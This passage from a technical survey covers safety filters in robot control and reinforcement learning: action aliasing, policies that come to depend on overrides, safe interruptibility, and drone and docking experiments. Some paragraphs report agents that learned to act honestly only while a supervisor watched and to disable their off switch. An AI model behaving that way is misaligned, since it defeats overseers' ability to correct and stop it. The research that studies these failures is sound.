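The network therefore learns to prevent drops with the smallest corrections it can. The operator can change w during use, and a lower value lets the filter intervene more. The table shows simulated results for a rubber duck, with 1,024 runs of 50 goals each.

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Mean time to the first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
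| Hard switch | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |
| Gradual, β = 0.9 | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s |
| Gradual, β = 0.95 | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Residual, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |

The hard switch reached the fewest goals and hardly reduced drops. Chuang and colleagues observed that an object in a seemingly firm grip can slip after a barely visible change in finger motion. A filter that waits for a clear warning may therefore act too late, which could explain why small, constant corrections worked better. The comparison covers only one object and one setting of the hard switch, and none of these learned filters has a safety guarantee.

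The team also tested the residual filter on a real hand with four objects. With motion capture tracking the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. Training the filter took about 4 hours per object, while retraining the policy to be more careful would have taken at least 28.

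### Stopping smoothly short of the goal

A smooth filter can still leave the machine stuck. If the goal lies beyond the limit, as it did for the vehicle at the wall, looking further ahead does not help. At best, the filter can bring the vehicle to rest at 9 metres instead of repeatedly reversing it.

Smoothing the correction does not remove undesired equilibria either. At the resting point behind the disc, both of Smaili and Berkane's weights are 1, so the blended correction equals the ordinary one and the vehicle stays there. The rubber-band argument also applies for any δ and μ, because the blended command depends continuously on position. Smaili and Berkane leave the stability of the filtered machine to future work.

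A planning filter can escape because its best plan may switch from one side of the obstacle to the other. The loader's multi-step filters got past the obstacle that stopped the one-step filter. But a plan that covers a few seconds cannot include a detour that takes a minute, so a long enough wall would stop those filters too.

The robot hand stalled in this way. In one test, the hand had to keep a lightbulb turning while the arm moved, and in 3 of 10 trials at the harder position the filter held the bulb safely but stopped it from turning. In another, the robot had to pick up a rubber duck and set it upright. It succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. Chuang and colleagues could not say exactly why, but neither the policy nor the filter had been trained to pick up objects.

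## What an override teaches a learning agent

Chuang and colleagues added their filter to a policy that was already trained. Many policies instead learn while a filter is running, because trial and error without one could wreck the machine. The learning program then receives only the reward and next state that follow the executed command. If the program treats the filter as part of the world, the policy is learning in a *filtered environment*. Details that seem unrelated to safety, such as whether the program logs the proposed or the executed command, can affect what the policy learns there.

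### Many proposals, one executed command

In the first braking example, the car is 27.2 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s, and a minimal correction limits its acceleration to 0.78 m/s². The correction reduces proposals of 1, 3 and 30 m/s² to 0.78, so all three lead to the same position, speed and reward. A hard switch replaces every rejected proposal with full braking.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many algorithms for continuous commands train two networks. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow a given command in a given state. The *actor*, which is the policy itself, shifts its commands in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. The true value is constant above 0.78 m/s², so an accurate critic's estimate is flat there, and nothing pushes a policy that proposes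 3 m/s² back towards the safe range.

When a machine takes several commands at once, the critic is flat only in some directions. If the filter picks the nearest safe command, it maps all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the edge of the safe range to the same command, but proposals that differ along the edge still have different results. At a corner, where two limits meet, it maps a wedge of proposals to a single command.

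Markgraf and colleagues show this effect in a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic and then adjusted the proposed command 50 times. Without a filter, the command reached the best value, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, it stopped outside the safe range, and even the corrected command fell short of the best one. Building the filter into the policy and differentiating through it does not solve the problem, because a small change to an unsafe command, perpendicular to the edge of the safe range, leaves the executed command unchanged, so the derivative in that direction is zero. An inaccurate critic can help, because its errors may give the flat region a slope.

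### Indifference, dependence and exploitation

Aliasing can make training *indifferent* between a reckless proposal and a careful one, because both earn the same reward. A finished policy shows *dependence* if it needs the override to behave safely or succeed, so its performance drops when the override is removed. *Exploitation* occurs when a policy earns more reward by triggering overrides than by acting safely on its own, so training favours triggering them.

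Suppose a car has to stop at a line in front of a wall, and the agent loses one point per step. Policy A never brakes and relies on the filter to stop the car. Policy B brakes as late as the filter would, so sensor noise triggers an override in one step per run on average. Policy C brakes early. The designer may also subtract a penalty p for every overridden step.

| Policy | Steps | Overridden steps | Total reward | If the filter is removed |
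|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | −10 − 3p | Crashes |
| B | 10 | 1 on average | −10 − p | Stops safely |
| C | 12 | 0 | −12 | Stops safely |

With no penalty, A and B tie at −10, so the reward doesn't show that A would crash without the filter. Training then produces one or the other by chance. A may have an advantage, because never braking is easier to learn than braking at the right moment.

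Any penalty above zero makes B better than A. When the penalty is above 2, B loses more from its single false alarm than C loses from its two extra steps, so training selects C. The car then learns to keep away from the limit, even though B can stop by itself.

The result also depends on how good the fallback is. If it can brake harder than the policy can, A can keep its speed for longer and finish in 9 steps. Its total is then −9 − 3p, which beats B's −10 − p as long as p is below 0.5. This is exploitation, because A gains a step by using brakes that it cannot apply itself. If the fallback is clumsy and A needs 11 steps, B is better even without a penalty. In general, if A needs n steps, B beats it when

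p > (10 − n)/2.

A better fallback calls for a larger penalty on overrides. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train with the same filter they will use later and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Reward alone can teach a policy to avoid these overrides only if they reduce its reward.

Many designers instead penalize the size of the correction, usually by w times its square. Suppose A proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² while the fallback brakes at 8 m/s², and B is already braking at 7 m/s² when the false alarm occurs. A's three corrections add up to a penalty of 3 × 11² × w = 363w, while B's penalty is only w because it was already braking almost as hard as the fallback. Even if A finishes in 9 steps, B now wins for any w between about 0.003 and 2, whereas the fixed penalty p had to lie between 0.5 and 2.

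An agent can still come to rely on a shield when it is penalized for blocked actions. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a shield performed worse once it was removed than agents trained without one, even when training had deducted 100 points for each blocked action.

### Which command the program records

At each step, a learning program stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state. When the filter intervenes, the program can store either the proposed action or the executed one. If the agent proposes "accelerate" and the filter stops the car, storing the proposed action gives "accelerate" credit for the stop, and A ties with B. Storing the executed action gives the credit to "brake".

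Storing only the executed command can cause a different problem. *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers all actions a′. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Near the wall, the filter never lets the car accelerate, so the estimate for "accelerate" keeps its initial value. If all estimates start at zero and every real step costs a point, "accelerate" looks like the best action forever, and the policy keeps proposing it. The maximum also carries this false value back to earlier states. Starting with low estimates for unsafe actions avoids the error.

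*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) trains the agent on both the action the shield rejects and the action executed in its place. The executed action gets the real reward, and the rejected one gets either a punishment or the same reward. If it gets the same reward, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them either, so the shield stays on after training in both cases.

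### Interruptions that should leave no trace

An agent may learn from an override even when the override is not part of its task. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner still considers the boxes outside more important.

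Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy rather than as an event in the world. A learning algorithm is *safely interruptible* if its policy still converges to the one that would be best without further interruptions.

Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, because its update uses the best next action, whatever the robot actually does next. A related algorithm, *Sarsa*, does not have it. Sarsa updates towards

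r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the robot really takes next. If interruptions often force a bad action in some state, Sarsa lowers its estimate for every action that leads there.

A small example with γ = 0.5 proves this. In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and stays in state 1. In state 2, action a also earns 1, but an interruption forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time, that policy is worth less than 1.75, while staying in state 1 is worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing a′ from the robot's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different action.

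Their guarantee does not carry over to a safety filter, which has to work every time from the first step. The robot must keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions cannot always succeed during learning. Under one permitted schedule, the robot obeys the stop button at step t with probability 1 − 1/ln t. After a million steps, it would still ignore about 7% of stop commands.

The aim is different too. The warehouse robot should ignore interruptions because they are not part of its job, but a policy that always runs with a filter has to work within it. If the policy ignores the filter, it can behave like the vehicle at the wall, which drives forward again after every override.

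### How four algorithms respond

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to other kinds of override. Their model is the usual description of a learning problem plus the probability that the machine executes action a, given the state and the whole policy. Because this probability can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before deciding whether to intervene. The paper compares four algorithms, all of which observe the executed action.

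| Algorithm | What it learns from | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action drawn from the policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action actually executed | Accounts for later overrides but not the current one |
| Evolution strategies | Only the total reward of each policy tried | Accounts for all of them |

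The first two algorithms converge to the policy that would be best if there were no overrides, provided training keeps executing every action in every state. A strict filter violates this condition, as in the example with the initial estimates. Empirical Sarsa may have no stable solution in some environments. Evolution strategies try variants of a policy and keep those that get more reward, including any reward gained because of the overrides.

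In one test, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, but 10% of the time, at random, it gets the option it didn't choose. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 for real. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either case. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

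Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in simulation, so the supervisor kept catching them. The payoffs imply that this strategy earns −2.6 on average. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw without supervision, and earned an average of 0.6. Evolution strategies behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task, which earns 2.7. An honest agent would earn 1.8. Each algorithm reached its respective policy in all 100 training runs.

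The algorithm with the highest reward had learned to deceive its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt therefore consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, because those algorithms' failures reveal the flaw in the reward.

Two other tests gave opposite results. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later actions are random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky.

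No algorithm behaved well in both tests, because each accounts for changed actions either in both tests or in neither. A designer can solve this by choosing which action to record in each case. If the program stores the intended action after the agent has drunk whisky, the randomness counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. If it stores the executed action when the supervisor steps in, Q-learning still leaves the switch alone. This works only if the change to the action depends on the current state and the proposed action, so it does not help with a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

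An agent that accounts for overrides can also try to avoid them. Langlois and Everitt distinguish between moving to states where overrides are rarer and changing the policy so that it no longer triggers them. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. If the filter makes no mistakes, the agent can avoid triggering it only by proposing safe actions.

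### The best safe reward in a filtered environment

Training in a filtered environment need not make the final behaviour worse. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for a *perfect filter*. They start from the largest possible safe set and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the machine inside. A perfect filter φ(s, a) turns proposal a in state s into an executed action and meets two conditions:

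1. The executed action is always safe.
2. If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem has three parts. Every training run that starts in the safe set stays there. Any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of the same kind also converges in the filtered one. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then running it with the same filter also comes within ε of the best reward any safe policy could earn.

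The third part follows from comparing two equations. Let V(s) be the most reward that the machine can collect from state s. In the filtered environment,

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · (average V of the next state) ].

For a machine without a filter that may use only safe actions,

V(s) = max over all safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · (average V of the next state) ].

As a runs through all proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions, so the two maxima cover the same options. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, and the best rewards are therefore equal.

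Under the same conditions, a policy can't earn more reward by relying on overrides, because it could have proposed every action that a perfect filter executes. For any policy that relies on overrides, another earns the same reward without triggering any by proposing the corrected actions from the start. The theorem doesn't apply to the version of policy A that finishes in 9 steps, because its fallback uses braking that the policy cannot command. In the 10-step version with a noise-free filter, A and B are equally good under the theorem.

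The theorem also needs bounded rewards and an environment and filter that stay fixed. The full proof, in the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, also requires the algorithm's own conditions, such as enough exploration, to hold with the filter on. *FAITH* (2026) also lets the policy adapt to overrides by training through a filter, with no safety term in the task reward. But its filter learns at the same time, so the environment changes during training and the theorem does not directly apply.

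### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the *Goal* task, the car has to reach a target without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the *Circle* task, it has to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall.

The experiments used two filters with the same learned fallback. The *value-based* filter uses a neural network to assess whether a state is safe. The *rollout-based* filter, like model predictive shielding, simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback, with standstill as the safe end state. Both filters ran with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the average number of violations. Each method had five training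 runs per task, each lasting 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Violations during training | Reward on Goal | Reward on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | About the same as value-based | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About the same as rollout-based | Similar to unfiltered SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Many | No better than the filtered versions | Below rollout-based |
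| CPO | Many | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very low, and still below rollout-based after longer training |

The rollout-based filter also made learning much faster on Circle. An unfiltered car often hits the wall when it drives fast around the circle, and the filter probably saved training time by preventing these crashes. On Goal, the shortest route is often clear, so the filter had less to prevent.

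These results support the claim that filtering need not reduce reward, although neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. They provide little evidence about whether the policies came to depend on the filter, because the reported measures cover violations, speed of learning and reward, but not the number of overrides or how the policies behave without the filter.

The theorem does not limit the number of overrides either. A policy that triggers the filter at every step can be optimal, as long as the corrected actions are good. Oh et al. mention earlier reports of policies that did not account for their filter and chattered against it. In the theorem's setting, training removes chattering only if it lowers the reward, so the motor wear and vibration it causes count only if the designer includes them in the reward.

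### When the filter has a memory

A perfect filter's output depends only on the current state and proposal. With hysteresis or a timer, the output also depends on past events. In the earlier example with two thresholds, the fallback takes over at 9 metres and returns control at 8. When the vehicle is at 8.5 metres and the capable policy proposes to drive forward, the vehicle moves forward at 1 m/s if the capable policy is active and backward at 2 m/s if the fallback is active.

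A policy whose only input is the position cannot distinguish these cases. Between 8 and 9 metres, the cycling vehicle moves forward two thirds of the time and reverses for the other third, so "forward" appears to produce no movement on average. If the policy learned to turn round before 9 metres, proposing "forward" at 8.5 metres would always work. The apparent value of an action therefore depends on what the policy does at other positions.

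Convergence proofs usually assume that the environment is *Markov*, which means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The designer can restore this property by showing the policy the active mode q and the remaining hold time τ as well as the physical state x. The next values of x, q and τ then depend only on their current values and the action the policy proposes.

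Alshiekh and colleagues use the same idea for shields with memory. In their water-tank example, a valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear. The 100-litre tank must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, so the shield blocks any attempt to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The learner has to see the shield's internal state, which includes how long the valve has been in its current position. If the shield replaces an unsafe action at random, the probabilities may depend on the visible state and the proposed action but must not change over time.

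*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the state in this way for any safety rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a small machine that processes events one by one and stores only which of a few states it is in. A policy that receives the automaton's state as input can behave optimally without any memory of its own.

In both papers, the memory is part of the safety rule. Closing the valve after one second breaks a rule, so blocking it does not block a safe action. A minimum hold on a fallback, however, can block safe actions, because the capable policy's proposal may be safe again long before the hold ends. During the hold, the filter replaces every proposal with the fallback's command. The maximum in the equation for the filtered environment then covers a single action instead of all the safe ones, so the two equations no longer match.

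If the fallback must hold a car still for three steps when one would be enough, the car loses two points. A policy that sees the timer can predict this loss but can't avoid it once the hold has started. The learner can still find the best policy under the switching rule, but that policy may get less reward than the best safe one.

A policy can sometimes avoid the loss by never triggering the fallback. This works if the capable policy starts in control, the filter takes over only in response to unsafe proposals, and the filter's measurements contain no errors. The best safe policy then never triggers a hold and earns its full reward. But many filters, such as SOTER, can take over before a proposal is unsafe. If the goal lies beyond the takeover threshold, as it did at the wall, letting the policy see the mode and the timer does not help either.

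A hold can also undo the effect of a penalty. Suppose the fallback in the braking example must stay in control for at least three steps. A already has three overridden steps, so its total doesn't change, but B's false alarm now lasts three steps instead of one. The car still stops on time, but B's total falls to −10 − 3p, the same as A's. No penalty per overridden step can now make B better than A, and C beats both once p exceeds 2/3. A penalty on the size of the correction still makes B better than A, because B's three small corrections add up to a penalty of 3w, compared with 363w for A.

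## Experiments on reliance and on training with the filter

One test for dependence is to switch off the filter after training and see whether the policy gets worse. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did this with 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They had tried to repeat earlier studies of safe learning and found that many comparisons favoured the safe method, for example by giving easier starting positions only to the agents trained with it. Almost all the reported improvements disappeared under equal conditions.

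### Docking with and without the filter

The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches the target, as in the docking study by Dunlap and colleagues.

Half of the agents learned with SAC and half with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). PPO is *on-policy*, so it learns only from commands its current policy chose, whereas SAC is *off-policy* and can also learn from commands from other sources. Each combination of task, algorithm, filter and training method had ten agents that differed only in random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. After training, each agent attempted the task 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

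The table shows how often the PPO agents docked in two dimensions. Explicit filters use a formula for the safe set, and implicit filters simulate the fallback.

| Filter in training | No penalty: filter on | No penalty: filter off | Penalty: filter on | Penalty: filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Explicit optimisation | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Implicit switching | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
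| Implicit optimisation | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

With three of the four filters, agents trained without a penalty needed the filter to dock. Removing the filter reduced performance most for the optimising filters, which make the smallest permitted correction. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that a switching filter lets the agent explore more because the filter intervenes only at the last moment.

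For agents trained with the explicit switching filter, success rate is a misleading measure of reliance. The unpenalised agents did not need the filter to succeed, but they depended on it for safety. With the filter off, they exceeded the speed limit for 155 of 230 steps on average, while the penalised agents exceeded it for about one step in 703.

If an agent performs worse without the filter, that does not prove it learned to rely on it. Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents with neither a filter nor a penalty for speeding. These agents docked in 73% of runs when the implicit switching filter was added for the test and in 27% without it. They can't have learned to rely on a filter that was absent from their training, and did worse without it because they had never learned to brake. Agents trained with the same filter docked in 34% of runs without it, so the filter had not kept them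 from learning a skill that unfiltered training would have taught. A third group, trained without the filter but penalized for speeding, docked in 91% of runs with the filter and 93% without it.

Comparisons between groups need caution because chance plays a large part. The study appears to have trained ten new unfiltered agents for each of the four filters, all in the same way. Without a filter or a penalty, the four groups had success rates of 20%, 27%, 37% and 47%. The gap between 34% and 27% therefore means little, but the fall from 92% to 34% in the same ten agents is hard to attribute to chance.

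Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed determines whether an agent becomes dependent, citing the wide spread of the results. The spread in success rates is weak evidence for this. They report a standard deviation of 0.47, but any set of yes-or-no outcomes with an average of 0.34 has that standard deviation, whether a few agents failed every time or all ten failed often.

### Why the penalty worked better in three dimensions

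In three dimensions, the penalised agents did not need the filter to dock. Those with the implicit switching filter docked in 89% of runs with it on and 92% with it off, and both explicit filters gave similar results. Turning on the implicit optimising filter, however, cut the docking rate from 80% to 3%.

The size of the penalty probably explains the difference between the two tasks. The reward function subtracted 0.001 points for each overridden step and at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit. A successful docking earns about 2.3 points. In two dimensions, the implicit switching filter kept the craft below the limit, so the agents incurred only the smaller penalty. They still triggered 108 overrides per run and lost a total of 0.11 points for them.

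In three dimensions, the unpenalised agents scored −33 on average in tests with the filter on. Only the deduction for speeding could produce such a large loss, so the craft must often have exceeded the speed limit despite the filter. An agent that relied on the filter during penalised training would therefore have lost about a hundred times as much per step. The penalised agents triggered one override in 1,000 test runs.

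The two-dimensional results clearly show dependence, probably caused by indifference. Before any deduction for overrides, the unpenalised agents scored about 2.2 points with the implicit switching filter, the same as agents that had learned to brake. The unpenalised agents may also have exploited the filter. They docked in 483 steps instead of 709, and because PPO discounts later rewards, approaching fast and leaving the braking to the filter may have earned slightly more reward during training. The study did not test this.

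The other results add little evidence about dependence on the filter. Most agents balanced the pendulum with almost no overrides. The SAC agents hardly ever docked, with or without a filter, probably because the designers had tuned the rewards for PPO.

### Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe commands

The way a filter handles an unsafe proposal also affects what the agent can try. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three methods. *Replacement* substitutes a safe command, *projection* picks the safe command closest to the proposal, and *masking* lets the agent choose only from safe commands.

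In the braking example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 27.2 metres from the wall, and any acceleration up to 0.78 m/s² is safe. If an untrained policy proposes every value from −8 to 8 m/s² equally often, about 45% of its proposals are unsafe.

| Method | What happens to the unsafe 45% | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback | The car brakes at 8 m/s² | The agent sees full braking very often |
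| Replacement at random | The car gets any safe command with equal probability | The agent tries all safe commands more often |
| Projection | The car accelerates at 0.78 m/s² | The agent sees mostly the edge of the safe range |
| Masking | The policy cannot propose them | The policy's own pattern of exploration remains |

Masking looks best in this table, but it requires the full range of safe commands at every step, whereas a filter that replaces commands only has to check one proposal. Krasowski and colleagues' version for continuous commands also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the range of all possible commands. In the example, that would limit the car to between −0.78 and 0.78 m/s² and rule out hard braking. If the car then used the full 0.78, only maximum braking would be safe at the next step, so no range centred on zero would be safe.

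Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three kept the machine safe. Replacement performed best on average, although it is the simplest, and penalizing each override improved the results further.

They also discuss which command the program should record after an override. They expect recording the executed command to work better with off-policy algorithms than with on-policy ones, because an on-policy algorithm assumes that its own policy chose every command it learns from.

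The pendulum results of Hamilton and colleagues fit this. When the program stored executed commands, the SAC agents scored 985 out of 1,000 with or without the filter. The PPO agents scored 851 with the filter but 307 without it, when they let the pendulum fall after an average of 65 of the 200 steps. In the docking tasks, PPO agents trained this way almost never docked. Storing the executed command is therefore a poor remedy for PPO, and the only success with SAC was on a task that needed almost no overrides.

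### How large the penalty must be

Hamilton and colleagues left open how the size of the penalty affects dependence. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied it over a thousandfold range. They made three changes to the training of a drone:

- The filter corrects the drone's commands during training.
- The reward falls by α times the square of each correction.
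- Each training run starts from a state in which the filter can find a safe plan. If it finds none, the program draws another starting state.

The filter plans ahead like the same team's earlier multi-step filter. The simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, but the filter's position limits were 5% tighter than the course, so the drone could not follow the whole course without violating them. The drone earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the course, for a maximum of 250. Violations did not affect the score.

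*Safety Filtering While Training* trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting points. The baselines had no filter during training, and some received a penalty for violations instead. The table gives the reported averages.

| Training | Score, filter on | Score, filter off | Rate of change of the command, filter on | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
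| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199 | 207 | 3.2 | 75% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

With a small penalty, the policies depended almost completely on the filter. At α = 1, the drone had the best score of all with the filter on and was nearly useless without it. At α = 10, the average score was the same with or without the filter, but individual results varied far more without it, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14, so some of those flights probably went badly.

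This dependence again looks like the result of indifference. If exploitation were the cause, the policies that relied on the filter should have scored clearly higher than the others while it was on. The scores were 214 points at α = 1 and 211 at α = 10, a difference well within the normal variation.

Every policy broke the limits once the filter was off, including the one that scored 211, although a larger penalty led to fewer violations. The violations by policies trained without a filter are not learned reliance, since those policies never had a filter to rely on. They even scored higher with the filter off, because they could then follow the parts of the course that lie outside the limits.

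The benefits depend heavily on the baseline. Compared with unpenalised, unfiltered training, the paper's text reports a score up to 7.3% higher and a rate of change in commands up to 75% lower. Its table implies maximums of 6.9%, at α = 1, and 82%, at α = 100, so no single value of α achieves both. α = 10 is a fair compromise, with a score 5% higher and a rate of change 77% lower.

Most of this advantage disappears against the baseline with a violation penalty of 0.1. Compared with that baseline, α = 10 gave the same score and slightly smoother commands. The filter's main benefit was safety during training, where violations fell from 67% of steps to 0.2%. The remaining violations occurred because the team let the filter relax its limits when it could find no permitted command. The good scores agree with *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, where filtering during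 training did not lower the final reward.

Training with the filter needed fewer steps but more computation per step. With α = 1, the drone reached 80% of its final score in a tenth of the steps the unpenalised baseline needed, and the choice of safe starting states contributed a good deal to this. Each step took about five times as long because the filter had to solve a planning problem. In a more detailed simulation, which was slow anyway, unfiltered training steps were only 13% faster.

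Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie five times with each controller. The new training raised the score by up to 20% over the unpenalised baseline and lowered the commands' rate of change by up to 35%. Against a baseline with a violation penalty of 1, the score was at most 1.5% higher and the commands were 7% rougher. The flights therefore confirm that ignoring the filter during training is a mistake, but they do not show that training with the filter beats an ordinary violation penalty.

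### Acting less often above a safety floor

A policy can also rely on the filter by design, because the filter makes bolder behaviour safe. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it before checking the machine again. Longer intervals reduce sensing, computing and radio traffic, but an unstable machine may fall over before the next check.

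The filter predicts how far the machine will tilt by the end of the chosen interval. If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, the filter applies a conventional controller and sets the shortest interval. The reward gives up to 2 points per step for stability and up to 16 for long intervals, and deducts 100 for each override. The tests were in simulation.

| | Pendulum | Cart with a pole | Quadrotor in a plane |
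|---|---|---|---|
| Longest permitted interval | 0.40 s | 0.32 s | 0.32 s |
| Mean interval, learned policy | 0.397 s | 0.308 s | 0.281 s |
| Mean interval, conventional timing rule | 0.202 s | 0.212 s | 0.080 s |
| Steps with an override, learned policy | 0.02% | 0.04% | 1.96% |

The conventional controller crashed within 2.4 seconds on average when it checked the machine's state at a fixed interval about as long as the learned policy's average. The learned policy avoids crashing because it checks more often when the machine is in danger.

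This is intended use rather than exploitation. The penalty for a single override exceeds the total reward for five perfect steps, and an override also resets the interval to its shortest value. The policy does let the pendulum lean further while staying below the 8.6 degrees at which the filter intervenes. Based on the reported figures, the pendulum was typically about 5 degrees from upright, compared with 0.2 degrees under the conventional timing rule.

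In the first of two experiments on the filter's role, Haroon and colleagues removed both the override and its penalty. The mean interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on the cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 on the quadrotor. The team seems to have trained new policies for this, so the result shows that the filter and penalty together help during training. It does not show the effect of removing the filter after training, and it cannot separate the filter's effect from the penalty's.

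In the second experiment, the policy chose only the command, with the interval fixed near the learned average. On the pendulum, the filter overrode 81% of the steps, and the mean interval dropped to 0.118 seconds. The full policy avoids these overrides by adjusting its timing, which is further evidence against exploitation.

If a policy never triggers an override, the machine behaves exactly the same without the filter, so no separate test is needed to show that the policy does not depend on it. The SAC agents triggered almost no overrides in the three tasks above. On a more complex quadrotor, the SAC agent held each command for 0.302 seconds on average and never triggered the filter. Although these agents had trained with the filter, they did not depend on it in the situations tested.

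The filter matters more when conditions change. With a pendulum 30% lighter than in training, the filter overrode the policy on about 30% of steps, and the pendulum stayed up in all 100 runs. The policy might well have failed without the filter, but safety filters are meant to handle such changes.

Penalties alone were not an adequate substitute for the override. Haroon and colleagues trained another version without the override, which instead lost reward when the same prediction signalled danger. Its intervals were 21% to 52% shorter, and on the planar quadrotor the tilt exceeded the threshold in 35% of steps. They say their own method has no such violations "by construction", but concede in the appendix that the stability proof does not guarantee that the tilt stays below the threshold.

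The choice of algorithm and stopping point also mattered. The table shows the best policy saved during training, but policies from the end of training were often worse. On the planar quadrotor, for example, the final policies triggered the filter in 12% of steps. PPO failed on the pendulum, where its policies either always used the shortest interval or triggered overrides in 45% to 80% of steps. Each override carried a 100-point penalty, so the frequent overrides reflected a failure to learn rather than a strategy for gaining reward.

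### Telling the policy where the limit is

A penalty tells a policy that it has proposed something unsafe, but not which commands would have been safe. Mohnot and colleagues studied this problem on humanoid robots. They used two *trackers*, TWIST2 and SONIC, which are neural networks that make a robot copy a given body movement. Both had been trained without a filter. When a filter based on control barrier functions corrected their commands, three mismatches appeared:

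- **Dynamics.** The robot no longer responds as it did in training. In one simulation, a correction to the torso led to a sharp forward bend and a raised knee, which made the next correction harder.
- **Objective.** The tracker still tries to copy a movement that the filter blocks. If the movement leads the hand into a ball, the filter holds the hand back and the tracker keeps pushing forward.
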